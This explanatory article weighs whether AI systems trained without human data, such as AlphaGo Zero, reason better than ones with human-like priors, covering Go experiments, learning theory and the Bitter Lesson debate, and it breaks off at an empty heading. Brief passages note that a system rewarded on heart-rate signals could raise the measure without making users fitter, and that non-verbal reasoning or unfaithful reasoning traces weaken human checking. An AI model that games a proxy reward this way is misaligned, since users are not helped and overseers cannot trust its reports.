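# Can AI systems that do not learn from or model humans reason better, and what are human-like priors worth?

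## Four ways an AI system can depend on or resemble people

Most AI systems in everyday use learned from human data, meaning records of what people did, said or wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human text. A few well-known systems learned without any such records. AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person by practising only against itself. Researchers disagree about how far that success carries over to other kinds of reasoning. Some think that human data and habits of thought limit what a system can discover, while others think that human-like starting assumptions make learning fast, reasoning easy to follow and systems trustworthy.

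Much of the argument runs together four properties that a system can have separately:

- It can have trained on human data.
- It can have a human-like prior. A prior, or inductive bias, is the set of assumptions that makes a learner favour some explanations over others before it has seen the evidence. Someone who watches a ball roll behind a sofa looks for it at the other end, because people assume that objects go on existing out of sight. A learner without that assumption would have to take seriously the idea that the ball had vanished, and would need to watch a good many balls before giving the idea up.
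- It can contain a model of humans, meaning knowledge that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do.
- It can reason in a form that people can read. Legibility is the usual word for how easily a person can follow and check a piece of reasoning.

Language models have all four to some degree, which is probably why the debate so often treats them as one thing.

### Learning from people and learning by trial

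Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human choices. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began this way. The London company DeepMind trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to predict where a person would play next. The network learned from positions in strong players' games, 30 million positions according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*.

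Pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, applies much the same idea on a far larger scale. The model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of human text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then train it further. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes one common method, in which people give each of the model's outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then makes the approved kind of output more likely. Those ratings are also human data, and training on them pushes a model towards learning what raters like.

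This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and choices that lead to reward become more likely. The reward need not come from a person. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. The rules therefore serve as a verifier, a program that checks an answer without human judgement. Other verifiers include proof checkers, which test every step of a formally written mathematical proof, and code interpreters, which run a program to see whether it works. A system with a verifier can practise for as long as its developers can pay for the computing.

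Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. After the imitation stage, AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program searched possible continuations, using the first network to propose moves and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions.

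A designer can build priors into a system, or the system can acquire them in an earlier stage of training. A base model that starts reinforcement learning is already more likely to produce the methods and explanations that are common in human text, so it finds useful answers far sooner than an untrained network would. Even Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading advocates of learning by trial and error, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that strong priors from human data have reduced the need for exploration, the resource-intensive process of trying unfamiliar choices to see what happens.

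### How the four properties come apart

| System | Trained on human data | Human-like prior | Model of humans | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program trained only by self-play | No | Hardly any: the rules and the shape of the board | No | No: people see the moves and not the reasons |
| Chess program trained to predict human moves | Yes, recorded games | Yes, picked up from the games | Yes, for chess moves only | No |
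| Language model | Yes, a very large body of text | Yes, picked up from the text | Yes, a broad one | Partly, where it writes out its steps |
| Proof-search program with hand-written rules | No | Only what its programmers wrote in | No | Each step is checkable, but a long proof can be hard to follow |

The chess program is unusual because it models humans and very little else, yet gives no readable account of any move. If it works well, it will make the mistakes a person would make. A language model can write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the intermediate text before its answer. That text may not match the computation that produced the answer, so the table's entry is only "partly".

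AlphaGo shows that two of these properties can conflict within one program. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professional Go players, by four games to one. Almost all commentators on the second game said that no human would play its 37th move, and Dean reports the engineers' estimate that a person would have chosen it about one time in 10,000. That estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human players. The program therefore contained a narrow model of humans but played a move that this model rated as very unlikely.

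An AI system trained without human data may still learn a model of humans. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They also describe a health assistant that would model its user by learning to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep will respond to a recommendation, and what the user will say next. In *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj raises other minds as a difficulty for the whole programme of learning from experience. For safety researchers who would prefer some systems to have no model of humans at all, excluding human data would not be enough if the training environment has people in it.

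### What "reason better" could mean

At least four measures are in play, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Final strength is how well a system performs after as much training as its developers can afford. Self-taught systems look best by this measure. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero, a self-play program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, kept improving with a larger network, more practice and more thinking time, with no apparent limit.

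The number of examples a system needs is a separate question. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more using a proof checker. Needing that many examples is practical when a computer can check each attempt, but it would not be if each attempt required a drug trial.

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Systems trained on human data have so far been more general, as Silver and Sutton concede. They write that the game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, and that training on human text gave language models a breadth those agents lacked.

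Systematic errors are mistakes that recur in the same direction, unlike random slips. A system that imitates people may copy their fallacies. A system that teaches itself will not get them from imitation, but it may have its own blind spots, possibly ones that no person would think to look for.

The question "Can AI reason better without human data?" may therefore have four different answers. None of these lists includes legibility, so a system could improve on every measure while its reasoning became harder for people to check. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

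### The case against human data

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Their 2025 essay is the standard statement of the case, though some of its arguments are rather stronger than others.

Their first argument is that high-quality human data is running out and that progress from training on it alone is slowing. If this is right, developers need another source of data, but it isn't a reason to discard the data they already have.

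Another argument is that human data limits what a system can achieve, because records of existing human knowledge don't contain new theorems or technologies. Human ratings impose a similar limit, because a system cannot learn a strategy that its raters undervalue. Kahn's example is AlphaGo's 37th move, which experts would probably have rated poorly. The argument is strong against pure imitation and against rewards that consist only of human opinion. It is much weaker against systems that begin with human data and then train against a verifier, as the mathematical successes in the essay did. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, which Silver and Sutton also cite, began as a base model pretrained on human text. These cases show that systems can surpass their human starting point, but not that the starting point held them back.

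A third argument is that an AI trained on human thought inherits its errors. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating on the results. This is a good argument for letting a system test its beliefs against the world. But it does not support starting from nothing, because the people who overturned Newtonian mechanics had studied it first and had ordinary human priors throughout.

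The last argument is about the medium of thought. Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation, and expect a self-taught system to find more efficient ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities instead of words. Their evidence is thin, and is mainly that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. This argument also has the most direct drawback, since a system that stopped thinking in words would lose whatever legibility words provide.

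Silver and Sutton propose replacing human ratings with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment that measure the effects of an action. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the weight of each signal according to how satisfied the user reported being. Resting heart rate is a much less reliable test of fitness than a proof checker is of a proof, and a system could improve that measurement without making the user fitter. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such failures gradually, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Their scheme still uses people, but they say a small amount of human data makes a large amount of autonomous learning possible.

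### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company takes a stricter position than the essay. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce an investment by their firm, Sequoia Capital, and summarize the startup's plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The company aims to build a "superlearner" that would acquire everything from motor skills to scientific discoveries through its own experience.

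Silver's public reasons are partly about performance and partly about the science. He told WIRED in April 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, that human data was like a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and that self-taught systems were like a renewable source. His scientific reason would hold even if human data turned out to be harmless. He gave it at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists meet young researchers. Physics World quotes him as saying there that supplying a machine with what people already know leaves open the deepest question for AI, which is how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself.

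Ineffable raised $1.1 billion for the plan in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major funding) (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The company had no product in September, when it was ten months old (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

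Press coverage through December 2026 reported no technical result from Ineffable, though reporters may have missed a paper. Huang and Lin write as though Silver were already showing that a system that learns only from experience in its environment can find ways of reasoning that people do not use. That is an investor's description, and the results they cite come from his years at DeepMind.

Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data a mistake and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning while it acts. Ineffable's agents, by contrast, learn inside simulated worlds, according to Constantin. Sutton and his coauthor on the essay seem to agree that experience should replace human data but disagree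 about where that experience should come from.

### The case for human-like starting assumptions

Cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT want to give machines something like the assumptions that young children seem to bring to the world about objects, space and other people's goals. Their main evidence for these assumptions is that children can often learn a new word, or how to use a new tool, from a few examples. Those examples are compatible with endless wrong conclusions, so children must be ruling most of them out in advance.

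This does not directly contradict the essay's case, because it concerns priors and the number of examples, while Silver and Sutton mostly discuss data and final strength. A programmer could in principle write in an assumption about persistent objects without using any record of human behaviour. It does conflict directly with an earlier essay by Sutton, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). According to the summary in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that essay argues that researchers keep forcing their own intuitions into algorithms, but methods with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing keep winning in the end. Sutton has argued against hand-built human priors in one essay and against reliance on human data in the other, and someone could accept either argument without the other.

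In a small recent project, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that uses human-like priors and no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers based on "core knowledge", the psychologists' term for assumptions that people seem to have from very early on. On ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks. Each task took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035, and people can read all of the system's reasoning. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. At least on this kind of puzzle, the approach was cheap and legible but scored poorly. Case and Danger do not want the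 field to return to systems without neural networks.

Many researchers belong to neither camp. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot of further progress from language models. Reasoning models already combine pretraining on human text with reinforcement learning. For the people who build them, the open question is how much the pretraining still contributes once reinforcement learning takes over.

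## What theory says about when human data and human-like priors help

Learning theory shows that how much pretraining on human text still contributes once training switches to reinforcement learning depends mainly on how easily the learner can gather experience and how often its early attempts succeed. No theorem establishes how large that contribution is.

### Every learner needs a prior, though not a human one

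Suppose a learner has to sort five kinds of mushroom into edible and poisonous, and already knows the answer for three. Each of the other two could be edible or poisonous, which makes four possible cases. If those cases are equally likely, any method of guessing will get one of the two right on average. The three known answers don't help, since they fit all four cases equally well.

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that much the same holds for learning in general, and he reviews the results in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020). If every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen. For yes-or-no questions, that means 50% accuracy, the same as tossing a coin.

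Wolpert does not claim that the world is like this. He uses the imaginary case to work out what a method's success consists of. For a search problem, where the task is to find the best option among many, his formula comes to this:

P(score) = Σ P(f) × D(f), summed over every possible problem f

Here P(f) is the probability that the world poses problem f, and D(f) is 1 if the method gets that score on f and 0 otherwise. The world enters the formula only through P and the method only through D, so a method can do well only if it suits the problems it will meet.

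Wolpert's best example concerns cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one that predicts best. Suppose a rival runs the same tests and keeps the one that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Nearly everyone would still back the scientist, so they share some assumption about what the world is like. According to Wolpert, nobody has managed to state that assumption formally.

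These theorems imply that every learner needs some prior, but they give no reason to prefer a human one. The theorems apply to people too. Human assumptions work to the extent that they fit the problems people face, and they may fit other problems badly.

### The preference for simplicity

Real problems differ greatly from Wolpert's imaginary case. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* starts from the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average when the problems in a set are equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, randomly shuffling the lengths of all the possible routes between some cities would almost never produce a real map,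 because similar routes would no longer have similar lengths.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) say in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems have low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in a fixed programming language. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Random data almost never have low complexity. At most about one random string in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Real data sets, by contrast, compress well, and so do the rules that connect their inputs to their labels.

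A learner that prefers simple explanations should therefore do well on many different problems, and neural networks seem to have this preference. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged each row as a small image, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated, unlike in photographs. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences as their complexity rose. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, which had not been trained, did the same. In a test on short strings of two symbols, these untrained networks produced simple strings far more often than chance would.

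That last result shows a useful prior in a system that has never seen human data. People designed the network, but they didn't deliberately give it a preference for repeating patterns.

Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind by saying that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world, so its success is consistent with his theorems. He also warned that showing the world isn't uniform does not by itself show which method to use. Goldblum and colleagues try to fill that gap by showing that the networks people already use are biased toward simplicity, as real data are. The two positions are compatible, and neither treats human assumptions as special. Preferring simplicity in general is a much weaker assumption than expecting persistent objects or agents with goals. Whether the more specific assumptions are worth adding depends on how hard it is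 to learn without them.

### What a bad prior costs

We can calculate that disadvantage with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In the rule's odds form, a learner multiplies its old odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the new observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose each observation doubles the odds of the true hypothesis. A learner that gives it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 starts with odds of 1 to 999. After 10 observations the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. A learner that starts at 1 in a million needs about 20 observations to reach similar odds. Either learner then needs about seven more to become 99% sure. A learner that starts at zero stays at zero however many observations it makes, because doubling zero gives zero.

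The learner that started at 1 in a million had a prior a thousand times worse, but it needed only ten more observations. The number of observations needed grows with the logarithm of how unlikely the truth seemed at the start. With weaker evidence, where each observation raises the odds by only 10%, the two learners need about 73 and 145 observations. That difference would still be trivial for a program playing Go against itself, but not for a medical researcher.

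The same logarithm appears in a standard guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the training examples by no more than

√[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

where P is the prior probability of that model and n is the number of examples. Four times as many examples halve the bound, while making P a thousand times smaller adds only about 7 to the top of the fraction. Goldblum and colleagues apply the formula to someone who picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test.

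A prior that assigns a possibility zero probability is dangerous because no amount of data can correct it, and a programmer can create one by accident. For example, a system that can only represent objects that persist will never learn the rules of a video game in which objects vanish. Goldblum and colleagues therefore recommend flexible models with soft preferences over models with hard restrictions. They combined a small image network, which did better on small data sets, with a large one, which did better on big data sets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of data set. A learner with plenty of data can overrule human-like priors if they take this soft form.

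The calculation makes learning look easier than it is in one respect, because it assumes that the learner keeps track of every hypothesis and knows what each one predicts. A system that learns by trial can't find out that an answer is correct until it has produced that answer.

### Why a head start matters for exploration

If a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each, and only one path earns a reward, random search finds that path once in 10²⁰ tries. At a billion tries a second, that would take around 3,000 years. If imitating people has taught the learner to choose correctly half the time at each step, it succeeds about once in a million tries, which takes about a millisecond at the same speed.

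| Chance of taking the right option | Tries needed on average |
|---|---|
| 10% at every step (random choice) | 10²⁰ |
| 50% at every step | About 1 million |
| 90% at every step | About 8 |
| 50% at 19 steps, 1 in 10,000 at the other | About 5 billion |
| 50% at 19 steps, zero at the other | No number is enough |

The 1 in 10,000 figure is the probability that AlphaGo's model of human players assigned to AlphaGo's 37th move. One step that people would hardly ever take makes the search about 5,000 times longer, but a learner that imitates people still does far better than one that chooses at random. Human data does real harm here only if it makes the probability of a necessary step zero, or so low that the learner will never try it.

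The example also exaggerates the value of imitation for many real tasks, because its reward comes only at the end. If the learner found out after each step whether it had chosen correctly, trying every option would take at most 200 attempts. Self-play also gives useful feedback from the start, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, because a beginner playing an equally weak copy of itself wins about half its games. A beginner at theorem proving has no such opponent, and on a hard theorem it gets no credit for a proof that almost works.

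In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel argued that imitating human text lets a model get some answers right, and that training on experience can build on those. Sutton disagreed. He said that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and that a language model has no goal that would make one answer better than another. But he allowed that people can usefully give a reinforcement learner prior knowledge, because reward provides something to check it against. This seems to concede most of Patel's point, since a pretrained model's guesses can be checked the same way once a verifier supplies the reward. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton replied that it is closer to computation than to learning how the physical world behaves. That difference limits how far the successes in mathematics generalize, but it isn't an argument against starting from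 human text.

### Does imitation put a ceiling on performance?

Silver and Sutton object to human data partly because they think an imitator cannot do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Transcendence* and then found a way around it.

If several experts contribute equally to the training data, a model that imitates the data perfectly will choose each action as often as the experts do on average. Its expected score is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

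But it depends on the model choosing each option as often as the experts did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option in proportion to its probability. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts and following the winner.

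A majority vote can remove errors that players make independently. If each player finds the right move 60% of the time and there are only two moves to choose from, a majority of three players is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 players about 98% of the time. With many possible moves, the players can be much weaker, because their wrong votes are split among many moves. If 30% of players choose the best move and the rest are spread over ten bad ones, the best move still wins easily. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random, and that it can combine experts who each understand a different part of the problem.

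To test this, they trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and the result, not the board or the rules. One was trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1,000 and 1,300 models both played at a level of around 1,500. Lichess uses a rating system similar to Elo, in which a player 500 points ahead wins about 95% of games, so the 1,000 model was much stronger than any of the players it learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model showed this advantage, as the proof predicts.

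Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's chance of winning, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish, by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This is roughly what we would expect if amateurs play sensibly until a moment when many of them blunder, each in a different way.

The 1,500 model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players vary less in the moves they choose, and suggest that this left less variation for the vote to average out. They describe a player rated 1,000 as similar to a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but say the same relation does not hold between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. This explanation fits the theory, but three models are weak evidence for it.

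Averaging fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for a trap, a faithful imitator makes that mistake 60% of the time, while a majority vote makes it every time. People share the well-known reasoning errors in this way, so a low temperature should preserve them and could make them more frequent. A vote also doesn't produce ideas that none of the voters had. Zhang and colleagues say they offer evidence only of fewer errors, not of solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

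Their ceiling assumes that every expert contributes equally on every kind of problem. They also leave open the case where people contribute mostly where they are competent, which may matter more for language models than for chess. In that case, even faithful imitation might beat any one person overall. Much of the written record is probably like this, since doctors write more about medicine than plumbers do. A model trained on the writing of both could know more than either without any vote.

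A system that only imitates people can therefore outperform the best individual in its data, but its performance is still limited. To discover something that no one in the data knew, a system needs search, experiment or reward.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, his best-known argument against human assumptions, Sutton (2019) argues that the same pattern recurs across 70 years of AI research. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing, which means that methods that look wasteful at the start of a project soon become affordable.

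Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision dropped its hand-designed features in favour of neural networks. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovery, namely search and learning, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry.

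The Bayesian example gives this some support, because a good prior saves a fixed number of observations, and that saving matters less as observations become easier to collect. But four fields chosen by a researcher on the winning side can't establish a general law, and Sutton himself says the vision networks still contained a few built-in assumptions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to that point within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He noted that designers gave those networks the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and argued that making a network learn this from data would take enormously more training. The networks also lacked other useful assumptions. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know that stop signs are red. In his view, people had shifted their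 ingenuity from writing programs to designing networks and training sets, and an honest comparison would count all the resources used. His figures included 2,500 watts for the computers in a self-driving car, against 20 for a human brain.

Later developments in network design have favoured Sutton. Goldblum and colleagues report that many fields have shifted towards transformers, a general-purpose design without the hard-wired assumption Brooks had in mind. A transformer for images did worse than an older network on small data sets and better on large ones, as both men should have expected. Brooks's point about total cost still holds, and it matters most to people who lack data or money.

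Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that scaling up language models increased their dependence on human knowledge, and that this is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is the thing to be modelled. Sutton warned against knowledge that researchers put into programs, but did not discuss the knowledge in the training data. A program can generate chess positions with almost no effort, but people had to write every sentence that a language model learned from. Learning from live experience has a drawback too, because a company that trained its customer-service chatbot that way would make its customers bear the consequences of the chatbot's errors.

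Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models both use massive computation and build in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why those systems couldn't start from a language model, Sutton said there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach they started with. If he is right, the problem with human data comes from how research communities behave, and a well-run laboratory could avoid it.

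In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask accepts Sutton's view that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but objects that discarding what people and nature have already learned would mean something like re-running evolution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in a post reproduced by MarketNews, where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a network a starting point for reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out a weakness in this comparison in a conversation with Karpathy, which thezvi summarizes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Human DNA holds only about 3 gigabytes, so evolution may have passed on a way of learning more than a store of knowledge. Pretraining passes on a great deal of knowledge, but it isn't clear that it passes on an equally good way of learning.

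### Human biases as a fit to human limits

If evolution did give people a way of learning, that way is adapted to their particular limitations. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names three: people have limited time, a single brain with fixed computing power, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. He thinks much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence follows from these limitations.

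People need strong priors because they have limited time to learn. A person gets well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived long. GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can often improve a system by collecting more data, but a person can't learn from more than a lifetime of experience.

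Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Mathematicians have shown that any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, and their methods fit into a booklet. Griffiths expresses this trade-off using rational metareasoning. A thinker with unlimited computing power would choose the action with the highest expected value, but a limited one should choose the line of thought that maximizes the expected value of the resulting action minus a penalty for the thinking. By that standard, a rough rule that is sometimes wrong can be the better choice, and some apparent human irrationality may come from using such rules.

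A machine with different limits may therefore need different biases. Griffiths expects human-like biases to be useful where a machine faces limits similar to those of humans, as in sciences with little data, software that must adapt quickly to a new user, or a space probe with scarce power and a slow link to Earth. His paper argues for this but reports no experiment, and explanations of why a trait evolved are hard to test. The argument also doesn't show that every human bias is a good solution to some problem.

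Griffiths probably overstates the contrast between humans and machines on computation. He writes that a machine with enough computing power would not need subgoals, but no machine has enough for hard problems. In the 20-step task, a checkpoint that confirmed the first ten steps would replace one search of 10²⁰ tries with two searches of 10¹⁰ tries each. Any searcher could benefit from such a checkpoint, so self-taught systems may well come to use subgoals too, though not necessarily ones a person would recognize. Griffiths notes that Go experts found the new programs' play alien partly because they could not identify a goal behind particular moves.

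The difference could be largest in communication. People teach and use language because they have no direct way to share what is in their heads. Machines can copy data and even whole trained networks from one to another, and Griffiths expects such systems to need language less. A system that learned without people would then have little reason to think in words, and its designers would have to give it one if they wanted to read its reasoning.

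## Controlled comparisons in Go, chess and shogi

Go offers something close to a controlled experiment on the effect of human data. In 2017 DeepMind trained the same neural network design separately on games between people and on games that the program played against itself. Learning without people should work about as well in Go as it ever will, because the rules determine exactly who won and a program playing itself always has an evenly matched opponent.

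### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that started with random network weights and repeated four steps.

1. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs **p**, a probability for each of 362 choices (the 361 points on the board, or passing), and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.
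2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The bonus favours moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search tests them. The share of simulations that went through each move then gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
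3. The program chooses its moves using **π** until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicts v = 0.6, the term is 2.56 when the player loses and 0.16 when the player wins. The second term penalizes the network for disagreeing with the search. Suppose the search gives one move 80% and another 20%, while the network gives them 10% and 40%. The term is then about 2.0, and it would fall to 0.5 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorizing particular games.

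The search nearly always picks better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network. The improved network then makes the next search better. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

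### The same network trained on human games

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They call these expert moves, although they label the games as amateur in one table. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games that neither network had trained on, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

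The paper is inconsistent about which network was better at a second kind of prediction, who would win professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network was better, but the table of errors lists 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-taught one. If the table is right, the self-taught network predicted the winners more accurately even though it had never seen a human game.

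The result is strong evidence that self-play beats pure imitation in Go. It is much weaker evidence that human data does harm, because the twin trained on human games was never trained further through self-play. The twin learned only from the one move a person chose in each position, and many of those people were amateurs. The self-taught network learned from a search that compared many moves and grew stronger throughout training. Models that imitate people can sometimes outperform them, as the chess experiments with low-temperature models showed, but the twin had little chance of keeping up with a network trained on an improving search.

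### How much of the gain came from dropping human data

AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether to start from human games, because it first imitated people and then improved through self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Silver and colleagues compared it with a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days and 29 million games.

| Program | Human games in training | Hand-made inputs and random playouts | Elo rating |
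|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | No | 3,055 |

A lead of 327 points should mean winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11.

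Master used the same learning algorithm, type of network and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but differed in more than its use of human data. Its input included features of the position that its programmers had designed, while AlphaGo Zero's input was only the stones. It also judged positions partly by rollouts, which are fast games played out to the end, while AlphaGo Zero relied on its network. The paper doesn't give Master's training time or exact network size, so those may have differed too. Any of these differences could account for part of the 327 points.

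The more famous result, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee after three days of training, is weaker evidence about the value of human data because the network design had also changed. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, and combining the move-choosing and position-judging networks into one added about 600 more. Master, which was trained with human data, was already rated 1,119 points above Lee, so most of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human games.

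In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's power to no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The comparison with Master is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. Settling the question would require training AlphaGo Zero twice for 40 days, once from random weights and once from the human-trained network, with everything else the same. Silver and colleagues report no such experiment.

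The AlphaGo Zero results suggest that starting from human play was worth little to DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player in less than a day, so starting from that player probably could not have saved much more than a day of its 40-day training run. We would expect this from the Bayesian calculation, since a better prior saves a roughly fixed amount of experience. A day of DeepMind's computing could still be a lot for a university or a hobbyist.

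### What self-play taught it, and in what order

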